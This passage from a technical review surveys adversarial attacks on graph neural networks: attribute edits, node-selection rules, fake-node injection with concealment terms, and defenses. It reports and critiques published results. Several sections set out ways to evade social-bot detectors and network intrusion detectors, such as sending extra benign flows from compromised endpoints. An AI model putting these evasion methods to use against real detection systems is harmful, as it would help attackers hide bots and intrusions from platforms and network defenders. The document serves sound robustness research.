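where $Z_i$ is the target's score for class $i$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term is the size of the change. The second is zero once class $t$ has the highest score. When an attempt succeeds, the method lowers $\lambda$ to look for a smaller change, and when it fails, it raises $\lambda$.

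Choosing which node to edit raised the attack's success rate on Cora (which Takahashi calls Cora-ML) to 99%, from 92% with a random node two links from the target. On CiteSeer, the attack succeeded in all cases even with a random node. To choose the node, the method scores each candidate using only the graph. For each neighbor that the candidate shares with the target, it adds one divided by that neighbor's number of links. A candidate connected through one paper with two links scores 0.5, while one connected through three papers with 20 links each scores 0.15. The highest-scoring candidate allowed the smallest change in 85% of cases on Cora and 90% on CiteSeer.

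Finkelshtein and colleagues ran nearly the same test as Takahashi. They edited a random node that was not a neighbor of the target, and the attack had to make the model assign the target a specific wrong class. Their attribute attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases on Cora and 8.8% on CiteSeer. They allowed up to 1% of the words to change, each switching between present and absent. Takahashi set no fixed limit on changes and let every attribute take any value between 0 and 1, although the original attributes are binary.

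The missing budget explains only part of the difference. On Cora, about 40% of Takahashi's attacks from random nodes two links away succeeded with a change of size 1 or less, which is the size of a single flipped word. Fractional values let the attacker spread that change over hundreds of words, which does much more damage than one flip. The 99% therefore shows how far a GCN passes changes along, but not that anyone could achieve this by editing a paper.

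On Cora, an attack from two links away changed the predictions for about 12 other papers, even with the best node, and those errors could expose the attacker. On CiteSeer, the attack "succeeded" in 8% of cases from three links away, although a two-layer GCN cannot pass information that far. In those cases the model presumably already predicted the class the attacker wanted, so a few of the other successes may not be due to the attack either.

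### Edits that somebody could write

If an attribute records whether a word is present, an attacker can flip it by adding or removing that word, but no text corresponds to a value of 0.3. If the attribute records how many times a word appears, the attacker can change it by adding or removing occurrences, but the count must remain a non-negative whole number.

Changes to embeddings are harder to reproduce by editing text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text, and each number usually depends on many words. Suppose a model represents a post by averaging the embeddings of its words, and the vocabulary has only two words, with embeddings (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.4). The second number in any post's embedding is then between 0.4 and 0.5. An attack that changes this number to 0 may fool the model, but no post can produce that embedding.

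The original Twitter data contained averages of word embeddings, so Finkelshtein and colleagues went back to the tweets, counted the 10,000 most frequent words, and computed gradients for the word frequencies instead. An edit can then be translated back into words if a real user could have the new frequencies. Many of the new frequencies may be unrealistic, because the limit on changes to the Twitter data is loose.

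Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much of an attack's damage remains after the attributes are turned into text. Their attacks add new papers instead of editing old ones, but the attacker must still write a text that produces the desired attributes. On Cora, the best attack on embeddings lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. When the researchers used software to turn the embeddings into text and then embedded that text, accuracy was between about 66% and 77%. Without an extra term that kept the attack's embeddings close to those of real papers, the text's embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones on Cora, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

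Attacks on word presence kept much more of their effect when turned into text. Lei and colleagues gave a language model the words that each text had to contain and, in one version, blocked the words it had to avoid. The resulting texts did about as much damage as the original word vectors. One version lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to 48.3%. The language models left out more of the required words as the lists grew, and on Cora and CiteSeer the attack worked best with about 50 words from a vocabulary of 500. The models were GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 model, so 2026 models can probably fit longer lists into readable text.

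## Attackers who can edit records but not links

An attacker can edit a record's text only if they control the record, and many attackers control a few records but no links. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) argue that detectors should use the graph partly because a fake account can easily change its profile and posts but has little control over its position among real accounts, since other people can refuse its friend requests. The best new edge would do more damage than the best new word, but an attacker who controls no links can't add it, so what matters is how much harm edits to a few records can do and which records to edit.

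### Choosing nodes without seeing the model

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) describes an attack for someone who controls a few bot accounts but can't hack a celebrity's. The attacker may edit at most 1% of the nodes, and none of the 10% with the most links (30% in a stricter version). They can see the graph, but not the model's parameters or predictions. They try to cause as many errors as possible at test time. The attacker adds the same small vector to the attributes of every chosen node, so the main problem is choosing the nodes.

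With access to the model, an attacker could choose nodes by gradient. Ma, Ding and Mei use a random walk instead. Suppose a walker starts at every node and, at each step, stays put or moves to one of the neighbors, with equal probability for each option. If $P$ is the matrix of these probabilities, $[P^L]_{ji}$ is the chance that the walker from node $j$ is at node $i$ after $L$ steps. The score of node $i$ is

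$$I_i=\sum_j[P^L]_{ji},$$

the expected number of walkers there at the end.

The walk works as a substitute because each layer of a GCN with plain averages weights a node and its neighbors equally, as does each step of the walk. After $L$ layers, $[P^L]_{ji}$ is the weight of node $i$'s attributes in node $j$'s output. The derivation assumes that ReLUs switch off every path through the network with the same probability, which only multiplies all the weights by a constant. It also assumes that every node's label follows the same distribution, which ignores homophily. Under these assumptions, the expected rise in loss from a small edit is proportional to the node's score, which the attacker can compute from the graph alone.

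In the earlier example, a paper has three neighbors with 1, 3 and 15 links. Its score for a one-step walk is 1.06, the sum of 0.25 for itself and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.06 for the neighbors. The average score in any graph is 1. Nearly half of this paper's score comes from the neighbor that has no other links and so depends most on the paper.

### Why the highest scores are a poor choice

On CiteSeer, editing the highest-scoring nodes raised a GCN's loss almost linearly as the edits grew, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Loss keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, but a misclassified node counts as only one error. Nodes close together also tend to influence the same nodes, so their errors overlap. For example, if editing node A causes ten errors and editing B causes nine, eight of them the same as A's, editing both causes 11. If editing C causes six errors on other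 nodes, editing A and C causes 16, even though B scores higher than C.

The corrected method, GC-RWCS, scores candidate nodes by counting papers instead of adding up weights. For each paper, it lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on that paper after a four-step walk. A candidate's score is the number of lists that include it. After each choice, GC-RWCS removes the lists that include the chosen node, rules out that node's direct neighbors, and counts again.

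The table gives accuracy in percent when the attacker cannot edit the best-connected 10% of nodes. JK-Net, or Jumping Knowledge Network, is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers. It had seven layers in this test, and the GCN had two.

| Nodes edited | GCN, Cora | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PubMed | JK-Net, Cora | JK-Net, CiteSeer | JK-Net, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 85.8 |
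| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 75.9 |
| Most links | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 63.4 |
| Highest random-walk score | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 62.1 |

The largest loss, 33.5 points for JK-Net on Cora, came from editing only about 25 papers. The GCN lost 7 to 10 points, and on Cora the attacker could do just as well by editing the permitted papers with the most links. JK-Net probably lost more because its seven layers can spread the effect of an edit to papers seven links away. Against JK-Net on Cora, choosing papers by the uncorrected score did less damage than choosing them at random, so the correction was essential there.

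The edits rely on stronger assumptions about the attacker than the choice of nodes does. On Cora, the vector adds +1 or −1 to 28 word attributes in each chosen paper. Because the original attributes are 0 or 1, this can produce values of 2 or −1, which don't correspond to any text. Ma, Ding and Mei also picked the words and signs using the gradients of the model under attack, averaged over all nodes. They treat this as a stand-in for domain knowledge, such as knowing which words are typical of a topic, but a real black-box attacker would have to get that knowledge elsewhere.

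### Influence maximization

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, did without this help. They trained 20 GCNs on different splits of the data and built the vector from those, and the attack still worked. They also used influence maximization, a known problem, to derive a rule for choosing nodes.

Influence maximization means choosing a few people to start a trend so that it spreads as far as possible. In one standard model, a person joins once the combined influence of those who have already joined passes that person's threshold. The attack has the same form, except that errors don't spread any further. If the attacker edits the set of nodes $S$, the model misclassifies node $j$ when

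$$\sum_{i\in S}[P^L]_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{m_j}{(w_k-w_y)\cdot\varepsilon}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the gap between the scores of the true class $y$ and the wrong class $k$ before the attack, $w_k$ and $w_y$ are the model's weights for those classes, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's vector. If the gap is 0.3 and the vector at full weight would shift the scores by 2 toward the wrong class, the threshold is 0.3/2 = 0.15. Two edited nodes with weights of 0.10 and 0.08 would together flip the prediction, but neither would alone.

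The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so Ma, Deng and Mei treat them as random and maximize the expected number of errors. If the thresholds are spread evenly up to some value $a$, this means maximizing

$$\sum_j\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[P^L]_{ji},\,a\Big).$$

The cap keeps influence on a paper beyond $a$, which is set at 0.01, from adding to the sum. Without the cap, the formula reduces to the random-walk score from 2020, which still counts influence on papers that the model already gets wrong. A second version, InfMax-Norm, assumes that the thresholds follow a bell curve. In both versions, adding a node to a set never causes more new errors than adding it to a smaller part of that set. This property, submodularity, guarantees that picking the best node at each step achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible result. Finding the best set exactly is intractable on large graphs.

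The practical gain over GC-RWCS was small. On Cora, the version with evenly spread thresholds lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 68.8%, compared with 70.0% for GC-RWCS. The main improvement is that the new rule explains why the older correction worked and has fewer settings to choose.

### GAIM: a different edit for each node

Each of these attacks adds one fixed vector to every node it edits. *GAIM* tailors the edit to each node and chooses nodes and edits together, using a linear GCN as its surrogate. For each candidate node, it computes the edit that would push each paper within reach hardest toward a wrong class. Because the surrogate is linear, the best edit sets the most influential attributes to their highest or lowest allowed values. For words, those values are 1 and 0, so this attack never produces a value of 2 or −1.

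A candidate's score is the largest number of papers it could push into any one wrong class. The score counts only one class because edits aimed at different classes can cancel out when the attacker combines them. The final edit consists of the changes that came up most often for the papers counted in the score. In a test on the three citation networks, using one vector for all nodes lowered the attack's success rate by 7.4 points on average, and ignoring the single-class rule lowered it by 4.1 points.

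By editing 2% of the attributes on 1% of the nodes, GAIM lowered accuracy by about 22 points on Cora, 20 on CiteSeer and 32 on PubMed, averaged over a GCN, a GAT and JK-Net. On a Reddit graph of 232,965 nodes, editing 0.1% of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. However, the Reddit attributes are embeddings, and the attack could set 5% of them to the most extreme values in the data.

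GAIM's lead over the earlier attacks is uncertain, because those attacks did much worse in the GAIM paper's tests than in their original papers. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent, with the best-connected 10% of nodes off limits to the attacker.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfMax-Norm, 2021 results | 69.1 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| InfMax-Norm, GAIM's tests | 83.6 | 64.9 | 81.8 |
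| GAIM | 67.6 | 57.1 | 61.1 |

In GAIM's tests, InfMax-Norm did worse on Cora and PubMed than editing random nodes, which suggests that the set-up didn't suit it. GAIM leads by 8 to 21 points in those tests, but by 1.5 to 6.4 points when compared with the 2021 results. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 attack could give words impossible values.

### Editing records before or after training

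These attacks all change the data given to a trained model. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, compared such attacks with attribute poisoning. They again assume that users control their own posts and can rarely change the network. Their test-time attack follows the gradient within a limit $\varepsilon$, much like the single-node attack on continuous attributes. One of their poisoning methods moves every record partway toward the average record, and the other makes all records resemble one another and differ from their originals. They conclude that test-time attacks usually do more harm than poisoning, though poisoning sometimes does more.

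The reported results don't support ranking the two attacks by how small a change each needs. For the test-time attack on Cora with $\varepsilon=0.1$, one table gives an accuracy of 1.0% and another gives 76.1% for the same norm. Accuracy is exactly 31.9% at every limit from 0.2 to 1.0, and the second poisoning method also leaves a GCN at 31.9%. Most likely, the model put every paper in the same class in all the cases with 31.9% accuracy, so both attacks can make the attributes useless.

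The first poisoning method had almost no effect until the edits were extreme. Accuracy on Cora was still 91.5% when every record was moved 90% of the way to the average, but it was 31.3% when they were moved 92% of the way. A 90% move makes the differences between records ten times smaller but keeps their pattern, so training can compensate with larger weights. The second method lowered accuracy on the edited records, while accuracy on clean validation data stayed around 90%. By Xu and colleagues' definition, poisoning should raise the model's loss on clean test data, so this attack worked more like a test-time edit.

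Neither kind of attack matches what a person with a few accounts could do. The poisoning methods edit every record in the graph, and the test-time attack edits the nodes with the most links, which Ma, Ding and Mei treat as off limits. Xu and colleagues also tested Nettack. It had a modest effect when it could change only attributes and a larger one when it could change edges too, in line with the 2018 results.

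### Fake accounts

Bot detection is a natural place to use these attacks, and *RoBCtrl* (2025) gives limited control over accounts as one reason why existing GNN attacks don't transfer to it directly. *Social bot detection on Twitter* (Liu, Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks five detectors on two datasets by editing only the accounts' numerical attributes. As Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe the method, each step picks one attribute at random, such as the number of followers, friends, posts or active days, and shifts it in the direction that raises the detector's loss, until the detector classifies the account as real. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) instead adds a new account linked to the bot.

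When the attacker had full access to the detector, the attack succeeded in at least 86.23% of cases for every detector and dataset. When the attacker had to plan the attack on a substitute model, the lowest success rate was 45.86%. Retraining the detectors on the successful attacks improved robustness by up to 86.98%.

An attacker can't directly edit most of these numbers, although Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan call the edits minimal and realistic. An account gains followers only when other accounts follow it, and each new follower adds an edge. It can raise its friend count by following people, but that adds edges too. Active days increase only with time. The number of posts is the only listed figure that an attacker can raise quickly without changing the graph. The attack limits each value only to the range found in the dataset, so if one account has a million followers, the attack may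 give a bot a million.

A detector could flag accounts whose follower count doesn't match their edges. This would work better for the platform than for outside researchers, whose graphs are often incomplete.

### Intruders on a computer network

Attackers can sometimes add links without the other party's consent. On a computer network, for example, sending one packet to another machine is enough to create a record of a connection, so an intruder who controls a machine can add links freely. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) tests attribute and structure attacks on the same two GNN detectors.

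In the graphs used by Venturi and colleagues, each node is an endpoint (an address and port on the network). Each edge is a flow, which summarizes one exchange of traffic by its duration, bytes and packets. The first detector, E-GraphSAGE, classifies these edges as benign or malicious. The second, LineGraphSAGE, turns each flow into a node and links flows that share an endpoint, so the traffic figures become node attributes. They also tested a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, which classifies each flow separately. The data came from CTU-13, which contains botnet traffic, and ToN-IoT, which covers several kinds of attack on connected devices.

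The attribute attack increased a flow's duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and packets, alone or in combination, by one of nine fixed amounts from 1 to 1,024, giving 135 variants. An intruder can make these changes by adding delays or junk data. On CTU-13, the largest increases cut the random forest's detection rate, the share of malicious flows it detected, to about 0.1. The two GNNs' detection rates averaged 0.93 and 0.92 before the attack and fell only slightly. On ToN-IoT, they didn't fall.

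In the structure attack, the intruder left the malicious flows unchanged and sent extra benign traffic from the compromised endpoints to random destinations. For most CTU-13 botnets, one extra flow per endpoint was enough to make E-GraphSAGE miss most of the malicious traffic. LineGraphSAGE tolerated more extra flows, but in most cases it detected less than half of the malicious traffic once each endpoint sent more than five. The intruder could not delete links, because that would require access to the equipment that records the traffic.

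Adding one flow per endpoint is a large change in the test data for the Menti botnet, which contain 204 malicious flows and 201 compromised endpoints. The attack therefore adds about one benign flow for every malicious one. Extra benign traffic hardly affected the detectors for denial-of-service attacks, but their data contained 4,630 malicious flows from 202 endpoints, about 23 each. An added flow also brings its own benign attributes, much as a new citation brings in all of a paper's words.

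In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) take the GNNs' resistance to attribute attacks as established and defend only against added links and nodes. They train E-GraphSAGE on clean traffic, then continue training with extra copies of benign flows moved to endpoints with few links. For Menti, average detection under added benign flows rose from 0.027 to 0.926.

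That resistance is less certain than Venturi and colleagues assume. The 135 variants used fixed increases that had worked against random forests, and none used a GNN's gradients. Their paper also lists an earlier attack in which the attacker planned attribute changes on a copy of a GNN detector. Those changes cut the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, from 0.85 to 0.5.

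## Injected nodes: why attackers combine new edges with chosen attributes

On many platforms, an attacker can add new nodes as well as new links. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that an attacker needs access to an existing user's account to change its profile or links, while anyone can register fake accounts. The owner of a new account writes its profile and chooses its first links, although other users may have to accept them. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, make the same argument about citation networks, where authors can hardly change a paper's words or references after publication but can publish a fake paper that cites whatever they like.

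### The edge's weight times the attributes

Suppose an attacker adds node $a$, with attributes $x_a$, and links it to target $v$. In the linear GCN, the target's score for class $c$ changes by

$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{va}\,x_aW_c+\sum_u\left([\hat{A}'^2]_{vu}-[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\right)X_uW_c,$$

where $W_c$ is the column of weights for class $c$ and the sum runs over the existing nodes. The first term is the new node's weight at the target times the evidence in its attributes. Without an edge, the weight is zero, so the attributes have no effect on a trained model. With an edge but no attributes, the first term is zero and only the second remains, which reflects the changed weights of the existing nodes. That can weaken a prediction, but it can't overturn one if every paper within two links favors the true class, because the weights are never negative.

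The earlier target has three neighbors, with 1, 3 and 15 links. A new paper linked only to the target gets a weight of 0.22. If each of its words counts 0.8 more for the wrong class than for the true one, one word moves the scores by 0.18 and 30 words move them by 5.3. If the attacker instead links the new paper to the neighbor that had no other links, its weight is 0.12 and the same 30 words move the scores about half as far as they do with a direct link. If the attacker links it to the neighbor with 15 links, they move the scores about a tenth as far as with a direct link.

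TDGIA's results show how much the choice of edges matters even when the attributes are good. The attack first links new nodes to targets that have few links or that the surrogate classifies confidently, then optimizes the new nodes' attributes within a limited range. The KDD-CUP 2020 contest let entrants add up to 500 papers to a network of 659,574. In tests on the contest's data, TDGIA lowered the weighted average accuracy of 12 defended models by 8.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the best contest entry. Choosing edges this way did nearly twice as much damage as spreading them evenly or at random.

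Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, use the same product to argue that injection can do at least as much damage as editing existing nodes. To imitate an attribute change $\Delta x$ at node $u$, the attacker links a new node to the target and gives it the attributes

$$x_a=\frac{[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}}{[\hat{A}'^2]_{va}}\,\Delta x.$$

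Their proof requires the fraction to be at most 1, so that the new attributes stay within the allowed range. But in the example, the fraction is 0.27/0.22, or about 1.2, if the edit is to the target itself. The proof also ignores the change in the existing nodes' weights. A factor of 1.2 barely affects the argument for small shifts in continuous attributes, but it matters for words, because no record can contain 1.2 of a word. Nor can a record contain the −1 that would imitate deleting a word.

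Chen and colleagues' experiments compare injection only with edge changes. They leave out attribute edits to existing nodes, partly because of this proof and partly because the integrated-gradients study found edge changes more harmful, so they provide no new evidence about those edits.

### One new node with one edge

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tests how much damage an attacker can do by adding one node and one edge after training. The edge connects the new node to the target or to one of the target's neighbors. The paper's first method, OPTI, adjusts the new node's attributes and edge together to lower the target's classification margin on a surrogate model.

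An edge can't move gradually from one endpoint to another, so OPTI gives each possible endpoint a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left((z_i+\epsilon G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((z_j+\epsilon G_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

$G_i$ is random noise that makes the search try different endpoints, and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest score. Without noise, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 when $\tau=1$, but the first weight rises above 0.9999 when $\tau=0.1$. At a low temperature, the weights nearly select a single endpoint but still have gradients that the attacker can follow. When attributes are binary, OPTI selects words in the same way.

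When attacked with OPTI, a GCN misclassified 100% of nodes in a network of Reddit posts, 98.60% in a network of Amazon products that people buy together, and 94.98% in CiteSeer. These figures include nodes that the GCN misclassified even without an attack, which made up about 22% of the test papers in CiteSeer.

The attacker also has more freedom than "one node and one edge" suggests, because the budget doesn't count the new node's attributes. In the CiteSeer test, the new paper could contain as many words as the longest real record. When Tao and colleagues lowered that limit to the average record's length, the misclassification rate fell to 86.97%.

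At that rate, 13% of papers are still classified correctly. In the single-node study, changing one gradient-chosen edge between existing CiteSeer papers left 11.9% correct. The data splits differ, so the two figures don't rank the attacks, but it makes sense that they are close, because both attacks can link the target to a paper containing harmful words, whether the attacker finds that paper in the graph or has to write it.

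OPTI computes each attack from scratch, which takes 1.17 seconds per target. Tao and colleagues therefore trained a generator, G-NIA, which produces each attack in 0.0025 seconds. Its first network uses the target's representation and the surrogate's weights for the true class and the most likely wrong class to produce the injected node's attributes. A second network uses those attributes to score the nodes that the injected node could connect to. G-NIA made the GCN misclassify 99.9% of the Reddit targets and 98.8% of the Amazon targets.

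A harder test used one new node, which could have more than one edge, to make the GCN misclassify three nearby targets. Two of the baselines copied the attributes of a real node and chose the edges at random. The table gives misclassification rates in percent.

| New node's attributes | Reddit | Amazon | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new node | 3.9 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Copied from a random node | 5.4 | 21.7 | 16.5 |
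| Copied from the likeliest wrong class | 6.4 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| Generated by G-NIA | 92.6 | 95.4 | 63.5 |

Copied attributes did little even when they came from the wrong class, and on CiteSeer the copied nodes made the GCN slightly more accurate. G-NIA also chose its edges, so not all of its lead comes from the attributes.

An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, shows how much the attributes and the edge each contribute. On Reddit, with a single target, replacing G-NIA's attributes with those of a random real node weakened the attack most. Choosing the edge at random roughly halved the attack's effect. When the edge network could not use the new node's attributes, the misclassification rate fell from 99.9% to 62%.

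Tao and colleagues take the fall to 62% as evidence that the attacker has to choose the edge and the attributes together, but it may partly reflect poor training. In a two-layer linear GCN, a new node with one link always gets more weight by linking to the target than to any of the target's neighbors, so an edge network that ignored the attributes and always linked the new node to the target should have done well.

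### Random attributes with chosen links

The 2018 study by Wang and colleagues also compared two attacks in a way that allows a test of what chosen attributes add. Their greedy attack starts with blank fake nodes and repeatedly adds the word and the link with the largest gradients. The other attack gives fake nodes random attributes and chooses only their links.

When attackers added three fake nodes per target and chose only their links, a standard GCN was 56% accurate on Cora and 55% on CiteSeer. Choosing the nodes' words as well lowered accuracy to 8% and 9%. In attacks on 100 papers at once, choosing the words as well as the links lowered accuracy from 61% to 3% on Cora and from 47% to 4% on CiteSeer.

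The benefit of choosing words as well as links nearly disappeared on single targets when the GCN took a plain average over neighbors instead of a degree-weighted one. Accuracy on Cora was then 10% when the attack chose only the links and 9% when it also chose the words. The reason is unclear. Wang and colleagues argue that a degree-weighted GCN should be more vulnerable when the attacker adds few edges, but it was much less vulnerable to the links-only attack.

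On a Reddit graph with continuous attributes, changing edges between existing nodes lowered a GraphSAGE model's accuracy only from 98% to 95%, while adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fake nodes can easily introduce new attribute values when attributes are continuous.

### Fake nodes two links away

In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) designed fake nodes that the attacker can reuse against any target. The attacker controls a few existing papers of one class and attaches two blank fake papers to each. At every step, the attack calculates gradients for about 20 sample papers and adds a word to a fake paper, choosing the word with the largest combined gradient among those the fake paper doesn't yet contain. It stops after 25 words. Linking any other paper to the controlled ones should then make the GCN assign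 it to their class.

With three controlled papers and six fake ones, the attack succeeded in 83% of cases on average across Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The rate ranged from 55% to nearly 100%, depending on the class. The six fake papers contain 25 words in total, about four each, far fewer than a typical Cora paper contains.

The fake papers are two links from the target, but their combined weight can be large. If the target has three neighbors of its own and each controlled paper has four other links, the six fake papers have a total weight of 0.20 in the target's prediction, compared with 0.11 for the controlled papers' own words.

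However, none of the experiments included blank fake papers, so the results don't show how much the chosen words contributed. The target also gains three links to real papers of the desired class, which could change many predictions even without the fake papers. G-NIA's ablation is better evidence for the value of attributes.

### Damage against concealment

The attributes that do the most damage also tend to make a new node unlike its target. Chen and colleagues prove this for a simplified graph in which nodes in one class have the attributes $(1,-1)$ and those in the other have $(-1,1)$. To attack a node in the first class, the attacker lowers the new node's first attribute and raises its second. If the new node starts at $(1,0.5)$ and each step changes both values by 0.5, its cosine similarity to the target falls from 0.32 to −0.32 and then to −0.71.

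Defenses that remove links between dissimilar nodes, such as the Jaccard defense, work well against ordinary injection attacks. Once the injected node's only link is removed, its weight is zero and its attributes have no effect. Injection was the stronger attack when the tested models had no defense. When they had one of this kind, ordinary injection did little or no damage, while changing links between existing nodes still made the models misclassify some targets.

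To get past these defenses, Chen and colleagues measure how similar the new node is to its neighbors:

$$h_a=\cos\left(x_a,\sum_j\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_a}}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the new node's neighbors and $d$ is a node's number of links. The attack then minimizes

$$L_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\bar{h},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average similarity over all the new nodes. If $\lambda$ is zero, the attack ignores concealment. A larger $\lambda$ makes it give up some damage to keep the new nodes similar to their neighbors.

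The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best model with a defense that compares attributes. Computers is a network of products that people buy together, and Arxiv is a large citation network. The last row is for an ordinary neural network that ignores links.

| Attack or model | Cora | CiteSeer | Computers | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
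| TDGIA with the similarity term | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| Network without links | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

With the similarity term, the attack left the defended GNNs less accurate than a model that never used the graph. The term made the attack somewhat weaker against an undefended GCN, and this weakening grew as Chen and colleagues increased $\lambda$. In 29 of 30 comparisons, the term still made the attack stronger on average across all the models they tested, with and without defenses. It made no difference in the other comparison.

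Wang and colleagues had tried another form of concealment in 2018. They trained a second network to tell fake records from real ones and rewarded the attack for fooling it. Accuracy on the attacked Cora papers stayed between 4% and 8% until this reward had more than ten times the weight of the attack's own objective. At 1,000 times, accuracy rose to 33%. Making the words realistic therefore weakened the attack little over a wide range of weights. Their separate test of realism was easy to pass, though, because they trained its classifier on randomly generated nodes, which may look nothing like carefully designed ones.

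An attacker can also avoid the problem by using real records. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attack connects real users from other graphs to the target graph without optimizing their attributes. No attacked test graph had lower homophily than the training graphs, so a simple homophily threshold would not have caught the attack. G-NIA's baselines suggest that the attacker must choose users carefully, since copying a random record did little.

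### Black-box attacks since 2025

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *JANUS* that concealment need not weaken an attack. Their method uses reinforcement learning, trying out new nodes and learning from how much each one raises the model's loss. It penalizes attributes that differ from those of well-connected real nodes near the target. A separate component tries to make the altered graph as a whole resemble the original.

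By injecting one node with one edge, JANUS made a GCN misclassify 66.9% of CiteSeer targets. The rate was 58.3% without the attribute penalty and 43.2% without either kind of concealment. The GCN had no defense, so concealment can't have raised the rate by evading one.

As with Metattack, having fewer options can help an attacker only because the search is imperfect. Staying close to real records probably rules out many useless combinations of words. Wang and colleagues found that their concealed attack sometimes did better than the plain one, which tended to get stuck. Concealment may therefore help an attacker with a poor search but hinder one with a good search, as Chen and colleagues found.

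JANUS's nodes were also harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard outlier detector on the attributes in a network of Amazon products. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance, the detector scored 0.90 for TDGIA with Chen and colleagues' similarity term and 0.48 for JANUS. Evidently, a node can be similar to its neighbors and still have an abnormal record. Cosine similarity depends only on a record's direction, so a node can match its neighbors' direction while its values are unusually large.

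The type of attribute made a large difference to JANUS, which reached misclassification rates of 41% to 67% on four datasets with binary attributes and 79% to 99% on four with continuous ones. Continuous attributes let one new node carry many more harmful values, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

Its lead over older attacks is less certain. G-NIA reached only 40.5% on CiteSeer in these tests, but in its original study it performed about as well as OPTI, which reached 87% with a record of average length.

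Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, published a newer attack, TIRBA, in July. The attacker sees only the model's output scores. TIRBA always links the new node to the target, so when the budget is one edge, the attributes are all it has to learn. It finds the class that the model considers second most likely for the target, averages the attributes of accessible nodes in that class, and uses the average to guide its choice:

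$$x_a=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{z+\alpha C+g}{\tau}\right).$$

$z$ contains the network's score for each attribute, $C$ is the class average, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the class average guides the choice, and $g$ is random noise. The sigmoid function converts each total into a value between 0 and 1. In the ablation on Cora and CiteSeer, removing the class average weakened the attack more than removing any other part.

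The table gives the misclassification rates of a GCN, in percent, when an attacker injects one node with one edge. PGD is a gradient-based attack.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 62.8 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 88.8 |

The random attack did little on Cora and CiteSeer, as in the G-NIA study, but it accounted for most of the damage on PubMed. The random numbers may be much larger than the values in real PubMed records, which would make even an unplanned node harmful, but Lan and Yuan don't explain how they generated the numbers.

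TIRBA's attributes may also be unrealistic. Its stated budget limits how many attributes can be above zero, but the training penalty limits only their sum, and a sigmoid never produces exactly zero. Unless the attack rounds the values, a step that Lan and Yuan don't describe, each new paper contains a fraction of every word in the dictionary. Takahashi's attack also had the advantage of fractional values. An attacker who had to supply the new node as real text could not use them against the models that *GRAPHTEXTACK* targets, which use language models.

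## Defenses and guarantees against attribute changes

Most defenses for GNNs look for bad edges and assume the attributes are correct. The Jaccard defense, for example, works only if the words it compares are genuine. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defenses selected from 49 published ones, and six of the seven were not designed to resist attribute changes.

The exception is SVD-GCN. It replaces both the adjacency matrix and the matrix of words with low-rank approximations, which keep only the strongest patterns. Its designers tested it against Nettack attacks that mixed word and edge changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues object that surviving these attacks doesn't show robustness to attribute changes, because Nettack mostly changes edges. A model could withstand them by filtering out bad edges and still fail when a few words change. In preliminary experiments with attribute changes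 alone, they found SVD-GCN little more robust than an undefended GCN, even though the attacks took no account of the defense.

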